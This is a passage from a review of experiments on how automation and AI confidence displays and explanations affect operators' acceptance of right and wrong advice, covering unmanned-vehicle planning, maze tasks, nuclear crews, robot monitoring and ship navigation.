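The researchers assigned each participant to one of five AIs. They measured discrimination by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 means the confidence is uninformative, and 1 means it separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly. The last column below is calculated from a formula in the paper, assuming the person makes the best possible use of the AI's confidence.

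| AI's accuracy | AUC | Participants' accuracy before advice | After advice | Predicted with ideal use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% | 66% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% | 71% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% | 75% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% | 82% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% | 78% |

People made better decisions when the AI's confidence better distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones, even though its accuracy stayed at 66%. The AI in the bottom row was right less often than the others, but people did better with it than with any of the first three. They could tell when it was wrong and use their own answer on those trials.

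The prediction assumes that people accept the AI's answer whenever it is more likely to be right than their own. If h is the person's accuracy alone, a is the AI's accuracy, and s is the distance between the AI's average confidence when right and when wrong, in standard deviations on a log-odds scale, then:

final accuracy = h[aΦ(r) + (1 − a)Φ(r + s)] + a[1 − Φ(r)]

r = [logit(h) − logit(a)]/s − s/2

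Logit is the logarithm of the odds, and Φ turns a position on the normal curve into a proportion. Φ(r) is the share of the AI's right answers whose confidence is too low for the person to accept them, and Φ(r + s) is the same share for its wrong answers. The first part of the formula covers trials on which people rely on themselves, and the second covers the AI's right answers that they accept. Participants came within about four percentage points of the prediction in every group. The formula treats all of a person's own answers as equally likely to be right, so someone who knew when they were guessing could do better than predicted.

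Every participant saw the AI's confidence, so the experiment does not show how much people gain from seeing it. Those in the top row saw numbers unrelated to whether the AI was right, which might have been worse than seeing none. The confidence of the most discriminating AIs also came close to revealing when they were wrong.

In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) tested whether people can learn to correct for poor calibration. Their 200 participants judged whether an AI was right on each of 50 trials. The participants thought they were counting dots, but the numbers of dots were equal, so they had only the AI's confidence to go on. The AI was right half the time.

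| How the AI reported confidence | Correct judgements, trials 1–10 | Correct judgements, trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (higher when wrong) | 42% | 69% |

People learned quickly that an overconfident AI was usually wrong when it reported about 50%, and by the end they did as well with it as with the standard one. The reversed scale was much harder: 44% of the people who saw it still got no more than 60% of the last 20 trials right. This suggests that discrimination matters more than calibration once people have had practice. But participants found out immediately whether each answer was right, and even the reversed confidence separated right from wrong almost perfectly. An operator who seldom learns how a rejected plan would have turned out could not learn to reinterpret the AI's confidence so easily.

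In *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025), participants did a ship-navigation task with an aid that recommended which way to turn to avoid another ship and was right about 87% of the time. In the second experiment, half the participants also saw the aid's confidence, but this did not lead them to follow the aid more appropriately or steer more safely. The confidence estimates were related to how difficult each situation was. Participants may have been able to judge some of that from the ships' paths, so the estimates would have added little new information.

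### When confidence should help

Confidence information helps only if it separates right advice from wrong advice well enough to change what the operator should do. The labels in the two-vehicle task had an AUC of about 0.70, lower than that of any informative AI in the 2025 dot experiment, so their small effect is not surprising. But good separation is not enough, because people did not benefit from the ratings in Bartlett and McCarley's task, which had an AUC of about 0.90.

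To benefit from knowing the AI's confidence, the operator also needs a better option than following its advice when confidence is low. Li and Steyvers point out that people who know almost nothing about a problem should accept the AI's answer every time, because even a doubtful answer is better than their own. Knowing the AI's confidence therefore cannot improve their accuracy. People with some knowledge can fall back on their own judgement, as participants did in the dot experiment. When there are only two options, even someone with no knowledge can benefit if low-confidence advice is wrong more than half the time, because they can choose the other option.

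Operators might also use confidence information to decide where to spend limited time. Tatasciore and colleagues note that Wiczorek and Manzey found benefits from alarms that indicated how likely a problem was, in studies where participants also had a second task. Students in the two-vehicle task had nothing else to do, so they could examine every recommendation.

A hypothetical example shows how much the same labels might help a busy operator. Suppose an aid makes 100 recommendations, 25 of them wrong, and marks 50 as "somewhat confident", including 20 of the wrong ones. The operator has time to check only 50, catches three-quarters of the errors among them, and accepts the rest unchecked. Checking 50 at random would catch about nine errors, while checking the 50 marked "somewhat confident" would catch 15. No one in these experiments had to ration their checking, so whether operators under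 pressure would choose this well is untested.

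## Why operators with an explanation still accept wrong advice

Students in the two-vehicle task accepted more than a quarter of the wrong advice, even though they had time to examine every recommendation and the fuller display contained the evidence of each mistake. In the 2024 experiment by Tatasciore and colleagues, the fuller display helped participants accept correct advice but hardly changed how often they rejected wrong advice. The same pattern appears in the pooled analysis in Tatasciore and colleagues' 2025 paper, and Pharmer and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which more transparency made people more dependent on automation. There are exceptions, such as the experiment by Mercado and colleagues, in which students also rejected more wrong plans when they saw the reasons.

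The fuller display made students more willing to accept advice, and the hit rate rose from 86% to 91%. If that willingness were the only change, the correct rejection rate would have fallen from 72% to about 63%. It held steady, so students must also have become better at telling right advice from wrong. On missions where the aid was wrong, their greater willingness to accept its advice cancelled out this improvement.

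### Three accounts

Automation bias is the most familiar explanation. Tatasciore and colleagues quote a definition in which people use an aid's answer as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". An operator who would otherwise have compared the two vehicles sees a recommendation and stops looking, so they don't read the evidence elsewhere on the screen.

A second account comes from theories of how people who supervise machines divide their attention. It holds that people look at information when they expect it to be worth the effort. In a simple version, checking is worthwhile if:

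p × q × L > k

Checking is worthwhile when pqL > k, where p is the chance that the advice is wrong, q is the chance that a check would reveal the mistake, L is the loss from accepting wrong advice, and k is the time and effort checking takes. Operators don't have to calculate this consciously. If an aid's error rate falls from 35% to 10%, pqL falls to less than a third of its previous value, and an operator may reasonably stop checking. An explanation can make checking more attractive by raising q or lowering k.

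The third possibility is that people do read the explanation and find it persuasive whether or not the advice is right. A calculation or a paragraph of reasons may make a recommendation look well founded to someone who has not checked any of it.

The table gives the predictions of a strict version of each account.

| Account | If mistakes become more costly | If mistakes become easier to see | If the explanation is hard to check |
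|---|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | Little change | Little change | Little change |
| Expected value of checking | People check more | People accept less wrong advice | Little change |
| Persuasion | Little change | People are less easily persuaded by bad advice | People accept more advice, right and wrong |

Real operators could fit more than one row. The same person might follow an aid out of habit on ordinary missions and check its advice more carefully when lives are at stake.

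### Making mistakes more expensive

*The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues, 2021) is the most direct test of the expected-value account with unmanned vehicles. Participants assigned vehicles to missions with help from an aid that was sometimes wrong. A payment scheme made some decisions riskier than others. Participants could check the advice with a calculator, but each use cost them money.

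On high-risk missions, participants used the calculator more, rejected more of the wrong advice, and reported a higher workload. People who had stopped looking once they saw a recommendation would not have behaved this way. The additional rejections could also come from a general wariness of the aid when money was at stake, but the extra calculator use suggests that at least part of the increase came from checking the advice.

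Participants with the more transparent display used the calculator less, and their decisions were no more accurate. The display also removed the extra time that people otherwise spent on high-risk decisions. Loft and colleagues regard this as a benefit, because people saved time and money without losing accuracy. The display may have provided for free some of the information people would otherwise have paid the calculator for, as the expected-value account would suggest. But people would also see less reason to pay for a check if the display had merely persuaded them. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by including mistakes that only the calculator can expose. Participants would keep paying to check for those mistakes if they understood what the display covered, but not if they just felt reassured.

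Tatasciore and colleagues did not find the effect of risk again in the first of their 2025 experiments, which used the same kind of payment scheme. The screen labelled each mission "Low" or "High" risk, and choosing the wrong vehicle on a high-risk mission cost students more of their bonus. They accepted and rejected advice in much the same way at both levels. They opened the fuller display on 40% of high-risk missions and 37% of low-risk ones (p = .10), and the data make a true gap above about eight points unlikely. The researchers doubt that students failed to feel the risk, since they knew it affected their pay.

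The likelihood of a mistake seems to matter too. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, participants took 14.3 seconds to make correct decisions when the aid was 90% reliable and 17.2 seconds when it was 65% reliable. Those with the detailed display also rejected a smaller share of the wrong advice when the aid was more reliable. The expected-value account predicts both results if people check a more reliable aid less, but it doesn't explain why reliability made no such difference to how often participants with the medium display rejected wrong advice.

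### Letting people ask for the explanation

If people read information carefully when they think it is valuable, those who ask for an explanation should make better use of it than those who are shown it automatically. Tatasciore and colleagues based two 2025 experiments on this reasoning. Each compared the sparser display, the fuller display, and a condition where students chose between them on every mission.

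In the first experiment, students had six seconds to look over the mission before any advice appeared. They then rated the mission's difficulty, chose a display and had up to 24 seconds to decide. The second experiment dropped the preview, the difficulty ratings and the risk labels. Students started with the sparser display and could click to the fuller one at any time.

| | Experiment 1 (73 students) | Experiment 2 (88 students) |
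|---|---|---|
| Missions on which students chose the fuller display | 39% | 43% |
| Students who never chose it | 12 | 21 |
| Students who always chose it | 4 | 12 |
| Hit rate with a choice, compared with the sparser display | Higher (p = .004) | Higher (p = .02) |
| Correct rejection rate across the three arrangements | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Sensitivity (d′) across the three arrangements | No significant difference | No significant difference (p = .07) |

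Students seem to have had sensible reasons for their choices. In the first experiment, they rated the missions on which they asked for the fuller display 5.5 out of 10 for difficulty on average, and the others 3.9. In the second, 63% of those who had used the fuller display at least once said afterwards that they had based the choice on difficulty. An explanation is worth more to someone who doubts their own answer, so this supports the expected-value account.

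Students did not catch more mistakes with the fuller display. In the first experiment, their correct rejection rate was numerically highest with the sparser display and lowest when they always had the fuller one. Their response bias was −0.30 with the sparser display, −0.42 when they had a choice, and −0.48 with the fuller display, so they tended to agree more when they had any access to the additional information.

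Students accepted 88% of correct recommendations with the sparser display, 92% with the fuller one and 91% when they could choose. Choosing therefore gave them about three of the four percentage points that the fuller display added, although they opened it on only 39% of missions. They may have opened it mainly when they were unsure about advice that turned out to be right, and it resolved their doubts.

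The experiments are a weak test of whether asking for information makes people read it more carefully. In the first experiment, students were no better at telling right advice from wrong with the fuller display than with the sparser one, so they had little to gain by choosing it. The researchers also could not simply compare missions on which students did and did not ask for it, because students asked on the missions they found harder. A better design would let students request the fuller display but grant only half of the requests, at random. Researchers could then compare the missions on which students got the display they requested with those on which they did not.

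Choosing may also have taken effort. Students in the first experiment reported a higher workload when they had to choose, even though that block was half as long as the other. The difference did not appear again in the second experiment, where participants could leave the sparser display alone.

In an earlier vehicle experiment that Tatasciore and colleagues describe, participants who could request information as needed did so on 68% of trials. They decided faster than participants who had to step through all of it, and about as accurately. Offering information on request may therefore save time, even if it doesn't reduce mistakes.

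### Reminders, deadlines and second tasks

Designers could also tell people to check. *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025) tested this in another unmanned-vehicle task. When a participant's trust in the aid was inappropriate, a message told them to take their time and check the display carefully. Participants who received these messages used the advice no more accurately than those who did not. A more transparent display improved accuracy, but adding the messages did not improve it further.

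The expected-value account can explain why the reminder messages failed, since they did not change the effort of checking or the consequences of a mistake. But it could have explained a success just as easily, by supposing that the messages made people think a mistake was more likely. The messages may also have failed because participants were already checking as well as they could. In that case, participants lacked skill, and asking them for more effort would not help.

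When people have less time to decide, each check leaves less time for everything else. Tatasciore and Loft, in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, compared decisions made under 25-second and 12-second limits. Accuracy fell and workload rose under the shorter limit. The more transparent display improved accuracy overall but did not protect participants from the effects of the shorter limit. Correct decisions in the 2024 experiment took about 11 seconds on average, so a 12-second limit would probably have cut many of them short.

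A second task had a similar effect in a 2023 experiment by the same group. Tatasciore and colleagues reported that greater transparency did not make up for the demands of the second task. It did improve sensitivity, though again more by helping participants accept correct advice than reject wrong advice. These results show that people need time and attention to use an explanation. They don't distinguish between the three accounts, because a person who is short of time might follow the aid out of habit, decide that checking isn't worth the effort, or skim the explanation and find it convincing.

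### Explanations from AI systems

Researchers who study AI advice usually call accepting wrong answers over-reliance, and their work provides some of the best evidence that explanations can persuade people. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020), people made decisions on three datasets with an AI that was about as accurate as they were. They did better with the AI's help, but adding explanations did not improve their decisions further. Explanations made them more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong.

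Bansal and colleagues point out that earlier studies had found a benefit from explanations only when the AI alone outperformed both the person alone and the two together. In that situation, an explanation can seem to improve people's understanding when it has only persuaded them, because they become more accurate just by accepting more of the AI's answers.

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, interpret the same results differently. One task was to judge whether a text was positive or negative, which people may find so easy that an explanation saves them no effort. Another used questions from the US law school admission test, for which the explanations may have been too complicated to help. In either case, an explanation would not make checking much easier, so the expected-value account predicts no reduction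 in over-reliance.

This reading explains why the explanations failed to reduce over-reliance, but not why people accepted more wrong answers with explanations than without them. If an explanation is too much trouble to check, people should accept about as many wrong answers as they would without it. Persuasion remains the more natural reason for the increase.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five online experiments with mazes. Each maze had four possible exits, only one of them correct, and a simulated AI suggested the correct one 80% of the time. Some participants saw only the suggested exit. Others also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze. Whenever the AI was wrong, its path went through a wall, so participants could find the mistake by following the path, without solving the maze.

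The table shows estimates from the first, second and fourth experiments. The paper describes its statistical models as linear, but the estimates make sense only as log-odds, so the last column converts them into an example of what would happen to people who otherwise accepted half of the AI's wrong answers.

| Change | Maze | Reduction in log-odds of accepting a wrong answer (95% interval) | A rate of 50% would become |
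|---|---|---|---|
| Highlighted path added | Easy (10 × 10) | 0.16 (−1.68 to 2.17) | 46% |
| Highlighted path added | Medium (25 × 25) | 0.92 (−0.31 to 2.08) | 29% |
| Highlighted path added | Hard (50 × 50) | 1.74 (0.89 to 2.76) | 15% |
| Highlighted path instead of written directions | Hard | 1.63 (0.69 to 2.57) | 16% |
| Highlighted path added, with bonuses | Hard | 2.47 (1.72 to 3.36) | 8% |
| Bonus of 50 cents per correct maze instead of 1 cent | Hard | 0.93 (0.41 to 1.46) | 28% |

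The highlighted path clearly reduced over-reliance in hard mazes, and did so again with different participants in the experiment with bonuses. The evidence is weaker for the researchers' conclusion that the path helped more in hard mazes than in easy ones. The estimates rise with difficulty, but their intervals are wide. Based on a rough calculation from these figures, the difference between hard and easy mazes is 1.6, with an interval from about −0.6 to 3.7. People also accepted few wrong answers in the easy mazes to begin with, which left little room for improvement.

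The written version of the explanation listed the same path in words ("left, up, right, up"). Participants who saw it accepted wrong answers about as often as those who had no explanation. This is evidence against the idea that people are persuaded by the mere presence of an explanation. But a list of directions doesn't give reasons for an answer, and prose that does may be more convincing.

The bonuses let us compare the two sides of the inequality. The AI seems to have been wrong on about a quarter of the mazes in that experiment, so someone who caught every mistake would have earned about 12 cents more per maze at the high rate and a quarter of a cent more at the low one. At the researchers' standard pay of $4 for 20 minutes, the first sum is worth nearly 40 seconds of work and the second less than one second. The higher bonus reduced over-reliance, but the highlighted path seems to have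 reduced it considerably more, so making a mistake easier to find may work better than giving people a stronger reason to look for it.

Vasconcelos and colleagues also tried to make mistakes impossible to miss. In one version, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong answer. Each person probably saw three wrong answers, so even if their decisions were independent, the true rate of acceptance could be as high as 6%. In another version, the path stopped at the wall. The 16 people who saw it accepted fewer wrong answers than people with no explanation, but it is unclear whether they accepted fewer than people who saw the ordinary highlighted path.

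The last experiment measured how much people valued the explanations. Participants could solve a maze with only the AI's suggestion for 100 credits, or accept fewer credits to see the explanation too. They gave up about 17 more credits for the explanation in medium mazes than in easy ones, and 19 more for a highlighted path than for written directions. The printed rule for adjusting the offer looks faulty, because someone who accepts 50 credits and then 25 would next be offered 37.5, when the offer should keep falling. The comparisons still suggest that people want explanations most when it saves them work to have one.

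Mazes are close to a best case for this kind of help, because every wrong suggestion came with a visible mistake that participants could check against the walls. As Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge, real AI explanations are less perfect, and some give only a rough idea of what influenced an answer. The highlighted path is also arguably a more detailed plan rather than a reason for one. Participants could judge it because they could see any obstacle in the way, as people could when judging a robot arm's planned movement in the experiment by Rosen and colleagues.

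Another approach is to make people think before they accept an answer. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which measures such as delaying the AI's explanation reduced over-reliance but also made people less likely to accept correct answers. Participants did best in the conditions they liked and trusted least, so such measures would be hard to introduce where people can turn them off.

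### What remains unexplained

The expected-value account fits these results better than the other two. It correctly predicted that people would accept fewer wrong answers when mistakes were easier to see, and higher stakes had the expected effect in two of the three experiments that tested them. But it is also the most flexible account, because after an experiment has failed, a researcher can nearly always suggest that the explanation took too much effort or the stakes were too low. The account is more convincing when researchers measure effort and value separately, as in the last maze experiment.

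The pattern at the start of this section is particularly hard to explain this way. A fuller display mostly made students in the two-vehicle task better at accepting correct advice, but if it made checking easier, they should also have caught more of the aid's mistakes. One possible reason, which no experiment has tested, is that confirming a recommendation takes less work than refuting it. A student who has made an arithmetic mistake and doubts the aid can see from matching symbols and amounts that its calculation is right, while one who notices a mismatch still has to work out whether the error is large enough to matter.

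Operators are also partly right to lean towards agreement, which the term "automation bias" can obscure. With an aid that is right 75% of the time, the response bias that gives the most correct decisions is about −0.61 at the sensitivity students had with the sparser display in 2024, and −0.51 with the fuller one. Their actual averages were −0.25 and −0.39, so they agreed too little to get the most missions right, though the fuller display brought them closer to the ideal. Even at the ideal threshold, a student with the sensitivity measured for the fuller display would accept about 29% of wrong recommendations. That is too many if accepting wrong advice is especially dangerous. The remedy is to help people tell good advice from bad, because making them more suspicious would also lead them to reject more correct recommendations.

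Some people may be unable to use the extra information even if they want to. *The benefits of automation transparency are dependent on human attention control capacity* (2025) reports that a more transparent display improved accuracy only for participants with better attention control. The expected-value account could explain this by assuming that checking takes more effort for everyone else. But there may be a limit to how much they can take in, in which case higher stakes or a bonus would not help them.

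Practice may matter for a similar reason. In the second of their 2025 experiments, Tatasciore and colleagues compared students who had the fuller display in a given block with students who had the sparser one. The fuller display made no difference in the first block of 50 missions, but by the last block, students who had it were more sensitive and accepted more correct advice. They may have needed the earlier missions to learn to read the graphs, so a short experiment could underestimate how much an explanation would help a trained operator.

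*Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* suggests tracking people's eyes, or covering parts of the display that they must uncover to read, to find out whether they overlook the evidence or fail to understand it. If they overlook it, designers could make mistakes more conspicuous or checking more rewarding. People who look at the evidence but don't understand it need training or a clearer display.

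## Judging proposals, supervising and monitoring

Nearly all the operators described so far had to accept or reject a recommendation. Many people who work with automation have a different job. A nuclear plant's crew lets automatic systems run the pumps and valves and takes over if something goes wrong, while a soldier accompanied by a robot may only need to keep track of it. In their review, van de Merwe and colleagues sort 17 experiments by which of three roles the operator had.

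| Role | What the operator does | Examples | Experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging proposals | Accepts or rejects a recommendation before anything happens | Choosing a plan for unmanned vehicles; resolving conflicts in air traffic | 6 |
| Supervising | Lets the automation act and steps in when necessary | Running a nuclear plant; steering a drone away from a hazard | 5 |
| Monitoring | Watches, with no need to step in | Following a robot that accompanies a squad; observing a self-driving car | 6 |

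How useful an explanation is can depend on the operator's role. Suppose a ship's navigation system plans to turn right, and its display explains that the turn is to pass behind a ferry. A navigator who has to approve the turn can look for the ferry and refuse if the system has mistaken a buoy for it. A supervising navigator has to notice the mistake while the ship is already turning, perhaps during a radio call, and early enough to take over. A trainee who only watches can explain the turn but can't stop it, so the trainee's knowledge doesn't make the ship safer.

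Where the information appears also matters. Someone judging a proposal is already looking at it, so they can read a reason printed underneath at a glance. A supervisor watching the radar may overlook the same words on a second screen, or miss something on the radar while reading them.

### Supervising a nuclear plant

Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, ran three experiments with licensed nuclear crews in a full-plant simulator. In the first two, the automation worked on individual components and included controllers, protections and interlocks (which block unsafe operations). In the third, an automated agent carried out a start-up procedure for the whole plant, and the crew had to intervene if it was interrupted. The table gives the displays and results as van de Merwe and colleagues describe them.

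| | Component automation (experiments 1 and 2) | Plant-wide automation (experiment 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Least transparent version | Conventional control-room displays | Process readings, from which crews had to work out the state of the plant |
| What the fuller version added | Automatic activity shown beside each component, detailed displays for controllers and programs, and verbal and visual reports | Separate displays of the current step, alerts, planned actions, and past and ongoing activity |
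| Response to faults | Faster | No clear benefit |
| Noticing deviations, such as alarms | Better | Worse |
| Completing the task | Better | No difference |
| Workload | Lower | No difference |

In the third experiment, crews with the separate displays also checked system information less often and noticed fewer deviations, which suggests that the displays drew their attention away from the plant. Checking less often would be harmless if the displays supplied the same information, and people in the experiment by Loft and colleagues checked less without becoming less accurate. In *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020) seem to mean the third experiment when they cite one from 2009 as a demonstration that information like that on the separate displays can overload operators and distract them from their core tasks.

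The separate displays may not explain the whole difference, since the component experiments also had some dedicated displays. In the third experiment, the automation also ran a procedure for the whole plant instead of single components, and the crew's job was closer to watching. Any of the three changes could explain the result. To isolate the effect of where the information is displayed, researchers would have to keep the plant-wide agent and show its current step next to the equipment it was operating.

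The second experiment also provides some evidence that giving supervisors reasons helps them. Crews reported better situation awareness when the verbal reports covered both what equipment had failed and why, but not when they covered the failure alone. In the first experiment, where the feedback never included the cause, the fuller version did not improve situation awareness. The result is plausible, because knowing why a pump has stopped is useful to someone who has to get the plant running again. But crews rated their own awareness, using the Situation Awareness Rating Technique, and van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that these ratings may reflect confidence more than actual awareness.

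A supervisor can also have far too little information. Skraaning and colleagues discuss the two fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in which software pushed the nose down because a faulty sensor indicated that the aircraft was climbing too steeply. The pilots had to counter this by adjusting the stabilisers by hand. But nothing in the cockpit showed them that the software was active, and Boeing had left it out of the flight manual and the training for pilots moving to the new model. Electronic stability control in cars also works silently, yet it saves thousands of lives a year. Drivers can do without a display of its workings, probably because they seldom have reason to overrule it.

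Fuller displays have helped some drone supervisors. In work reviewed by van de Merwe and colleagues, participants searched a target area with a drone and took manual control to avoid hazards. Their situation awareness improved when they could see the drone's previous, present or projected flight path, and when the drone could send messages such as "Please control my altitude and speed, I can follow my flight path". Their workload fell, and there was some evidence that they avoided hazards sooner and found more items. This message specifies which part of the flying the operator has to do, which is useful only to someone who shares the controls, and it gives no reason for the drone's plan.

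### Watching a robot

Boyce, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member*, had 45 college students watch a vehicle icon move across a map. It represented a ground robot travelling with a squad of soldiers. The students had no control over the robot, and the researchers set up a camera in case anyone began to fall asleep. Each group of 15 had a different display:

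- The least transparent display showed the robot's current status. Four icons, for perception, battery, mechanical condition and communication, turned green, yellow or red. Apart from markers along the route, the students had no information about the robot's intentions.
- The second display added zones where shelling, radio conditions or terrain could help or hinder the robot, which explained changes in its status.
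- The third also had icons for the robot's expected status at the end of the route, and varied the opacity of the zones to show which were uncertain.

The researchers paused the task to ask questions. The table gives the average scores on five of them.

| Question | Status | Status and reasons | Status, reasons and projections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which resources are currently green? | 92% | 86% | 87% |
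| Which resources were last reduced? | 79% | 87% | 76% |
| Which resource is of least concern? | 82% | 78% | 77% |
| When did the status last change? | 60% | 63% | 64% |
| Average of the four questions above | 78% | 78% | 76% |
| Why were the resources reduced? | 31% | 86% | 79% |

All three groups could answer the first four questions from their screens. The groups differed significantly when the four questions were tested together (p = .014), and Boyce and colleagues take this as partial support for their prediction that awareness would rise with each level of transparency. The averages don't support that reading because they are almost equal, and no follow-up comparison on a single question was significant. At most, the groups differed slightly in which questions they answered well.

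The last question shows a much larger difference. Students who could see the zones usually knew why the robot's resources had fallen, and those who saw only the status icons did not. The researchers left this question out of their three-way analysis as unfair to the status group, whose screens did not contain the answer. It would be an unfair test of how closely people were watching, but if the aim is to find out what people know when they are and aren't shown reasons, this unsurprising gap is the main result.

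Projections made no measurable difference to the students' answers, and few students seem to have used them. When the researchers asked which parts of the display had been useful, 11 of the 15 students shown status and reasons without projections named the zones. In the group also shown projections, 12 named the current status icons, three named the zones, and nobody named the projected status icons or the signs of uncertainty. The current and projected icons looked alike, and Boyce and colleagues suggest presenting the projections differently.

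Workload did not differ significantly among the groups. One of the three trust questionnaires gave a borderline result (p = .045). Trust rose from 57 to 61 in the group with status and reasons and fell slightly in the other two. With 15 people per group, the experiment had a good chance of detecting a difference only if it was about one standard deviation or larger, and the authors recommend treating it as a pilot study.

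In other experiments with the squad robot, people also had to watch for threats, and the least transparent display in one of these showed the robot's current resource levels. The review by van de Merwe and colleagues includes the following results:

- People understood and anticipated the robot's behaviour better in one experiment when the display added hazards, constraints and uncertainty.
- In another, the sparser version showed surface-level information and the fuller one added the factors behind it. Situation awareness did not improve.
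- Eye tracking in one experiment found that people's gaze rested longer on displays with more symbols.
- More information had little effect on how accurately people detected targets.

Longer looks at the display could be a cost to someone who also has to watch for threats, but the results for targets give little sign of one. The benefits to awareness seem modest too. Skraaning and colleagues note that several results in a 2016 squad-robot experiment by Selkowitz and colleagues matched the SAT model's predictions, but that the effects were small. (They print the effect sizes as 0.6 to 0.7, which would be enormous for this measure, so they presumably mean 0.06 to 0.07.)

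People watching the robot could not improve its performance, because they had no way to influence it. Experiments on monitoring can therefore find gains in knowledge, trust or comfort, or a change in how well people do something else. Van de Merwe and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants flew alongside an automated wingman. Their workload was lower when the wingman communicated its intention to support them and correct their errors. Stating the intention helped participants, even if they had no decision to make about it.

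### Finding a hostile ship

A person judging proposals may also have to gather the evidence. Patton, Wickens and colleagues (2023), in *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, tested 126 people online in a task loosely modelled on a naval radar display. Each participant moved their own ship one step at a time among six others, one of which was hostile. The hostile ship either hunted the participant's ship by closing in on it or shadowed it by copying its movements. About a quarter of every ship's moves were random, so participants had to compare several moves before they could be confident. They could stop after any number of moves from five to 35 and say which ship was hostile and whether it was hunting or shadowing.

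From the sixth move, an aid highlighted the most suspicious ship in yellow. Half the participants saw only the highlight, while the others also got a reason, such as a message that ship 2 had shadowed them on 13 of their last 15 moves.

Participants had been right about half the time without the highlight and were right on 75% of trials with it, although the aid alone would have scored 87%. The reason had no significant effect on any performance measure.

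| | Highlight only | Highlight and reason | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the aid | 86% | 88% | .30 |
| Agreed when the aid was wrong | 68% | 74% | .39 |
| Moves before deciding | 15.1 | 16.5 | .24 |
| Trust, from 1 to 7 | 5.03 | 5.49 | .03 |

Accuracy did not differ significantly either (p = .45). Given this result and the group sizes, accuracy is unlikely to have changed by much more than half a standard deviation in either direction, but it may have changed slightly. The reason's only clear effect was to raise trust, and it did not improve people's decisions about when to rely on the aid.

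Participants seem to have read the message, because they paused for 2.3 seconds when it first appeared, compared with 1.7 seconds on the previous move, and the other group showed no such delay. The ships moved only when the participant did, so time was not short. Patton and colleagues suggest that remembering the earlier moves left people with too little mental capacity to use the reason, or that the reason repeated what they could already see. The second suggestion has some support. In both groups, people who picked the right ship also identified its behaviour about 93% of the time, so once the highlight had directed them to a ship, they seldom needed to read what it was doing.

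The message also left out the score of the next most suspicious ship, which would have been the most useful information for catching a mistake. A ship that has apparently shadowed the participant on 13 of 15 moves looks guilty, but that count means much less if another ship has a score of 12. The pilots in the experiment by Sadler and colleagues had a similar problem, since they could read why a runway was risky but not how the alternatives compared.

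### Avoiding a collision

The students in *Transparent systems, opaque results* had to decide more quickly. Pharmer and colleagues gave them 40 simulated encounters with another ship, 32 of which required a turn. After 16 seconds, an aid called Caskade recommended turning left, turning right or staying on course, and the student had eight seconds to pause the simulation and choose. Afterwards, the students received a score for the distance between the ships, the efficiency of the manoeuvre and compliance with the collision rules. These rules generally required them to turn right and pass behind the other ship.

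In the first experiment, all 72 students saw the recommendation without a reason. The transparency was in the instructions, which explained that Caskade considered the collision rules as well as safety and efficiency. Every student received this explanation, so the paper compares them with students in an earlier study, whose version of Caskade ignored the rules. Students accepted 61% of the correct recommendations to turn left, compared with 48% in the earlier study. These recommendations went against the usual rule, so knowing that the aid had considered it may have reassured people. But the aid's calculation had changed along with the instructions, and the comparison can't separate the effects of the two changes.

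The paper also contradicts itself about whether the ships ended up farther apart. The discussion of the first experiment reports that safety improved, while the general discussion describes the distances as equivalent to those in the earlier study. The paper is consistent only about the increase in acceptance.

The second experiment, with 56 students, properly compared the recommendation alone with the recommendation plus Caskade's confidence. This time the aid was right on 24 of the 32 turns, or 75%. Students who saw the confidence figures accepted 75% of its turn recommendations, and those who didn't accepted 72%. When the advice was wrong, the two groups accepted it 61% and 51% of the time, respectively. Neither difference was statistically significant, and the confidence figures did not affect trust or the distance between the ships.

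The confidence figures gave students little reason to behave differently. They ranged only from 65% to 80%, although Caskade's accuracy varied much more. It was right on all nine of the easiest problems and seven of the 12 hardest. Even on the hardest, following its advice was more likely to be right than doing the opposite, unless the student had some other reason to doubt it.

The safety measure, the distance between the ships, is also a poor guide to whether students caught the aid's mistakes. According to the paper's figures, students who followed wrong advice stayed about 57 pixels from the other ship, and those who rejected it came within about 21. Either the labels are reversed, or much of the "wrong" advice was safe but did badly on efficiency or the collision rules. If it was safe, a display that helped students reject more of it would have brought the ships closer together.

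### Professional navigators

Students steering a dot on a laptop may not behave like professional navigators. In a 2024 experiment, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues asked 34 nautical navigators to interpret the output of an autonomous system for avoiding collisions and groundings (*The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload*). The experiment used 16 traffic situations of varying complexity and four levels of transparency, which differed in how much the navigators could see of the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and input data. The published summary does not specify which of these the lowest level included, so the experiment cannot be treated as a test of a plan-only display.

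The navigators had better situation awareness with more transparent displays, and their workload did not rise. But they took longer to understand the system's decisions and planned actions when the display included its reasoning. Complex traffic made everything harder, except that with more transparency, the navigators understood the system's reasoning about as well as they did in simple traffic.

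Part of the improvement in awareness may be unsurprising, as in the ground-robot study, because people can more easily answer questions about reasoning that is on the screen. The extra reading time is more informative, because even experienced navigators needed it to take in the reasons. A few seconds may matter a great deal to an officer who has to decide whether to take over, though they hardly matter to one reviewing a planned turn well in advance. The researchers advise caution in using such displays when time is critical.

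### Drones that talk

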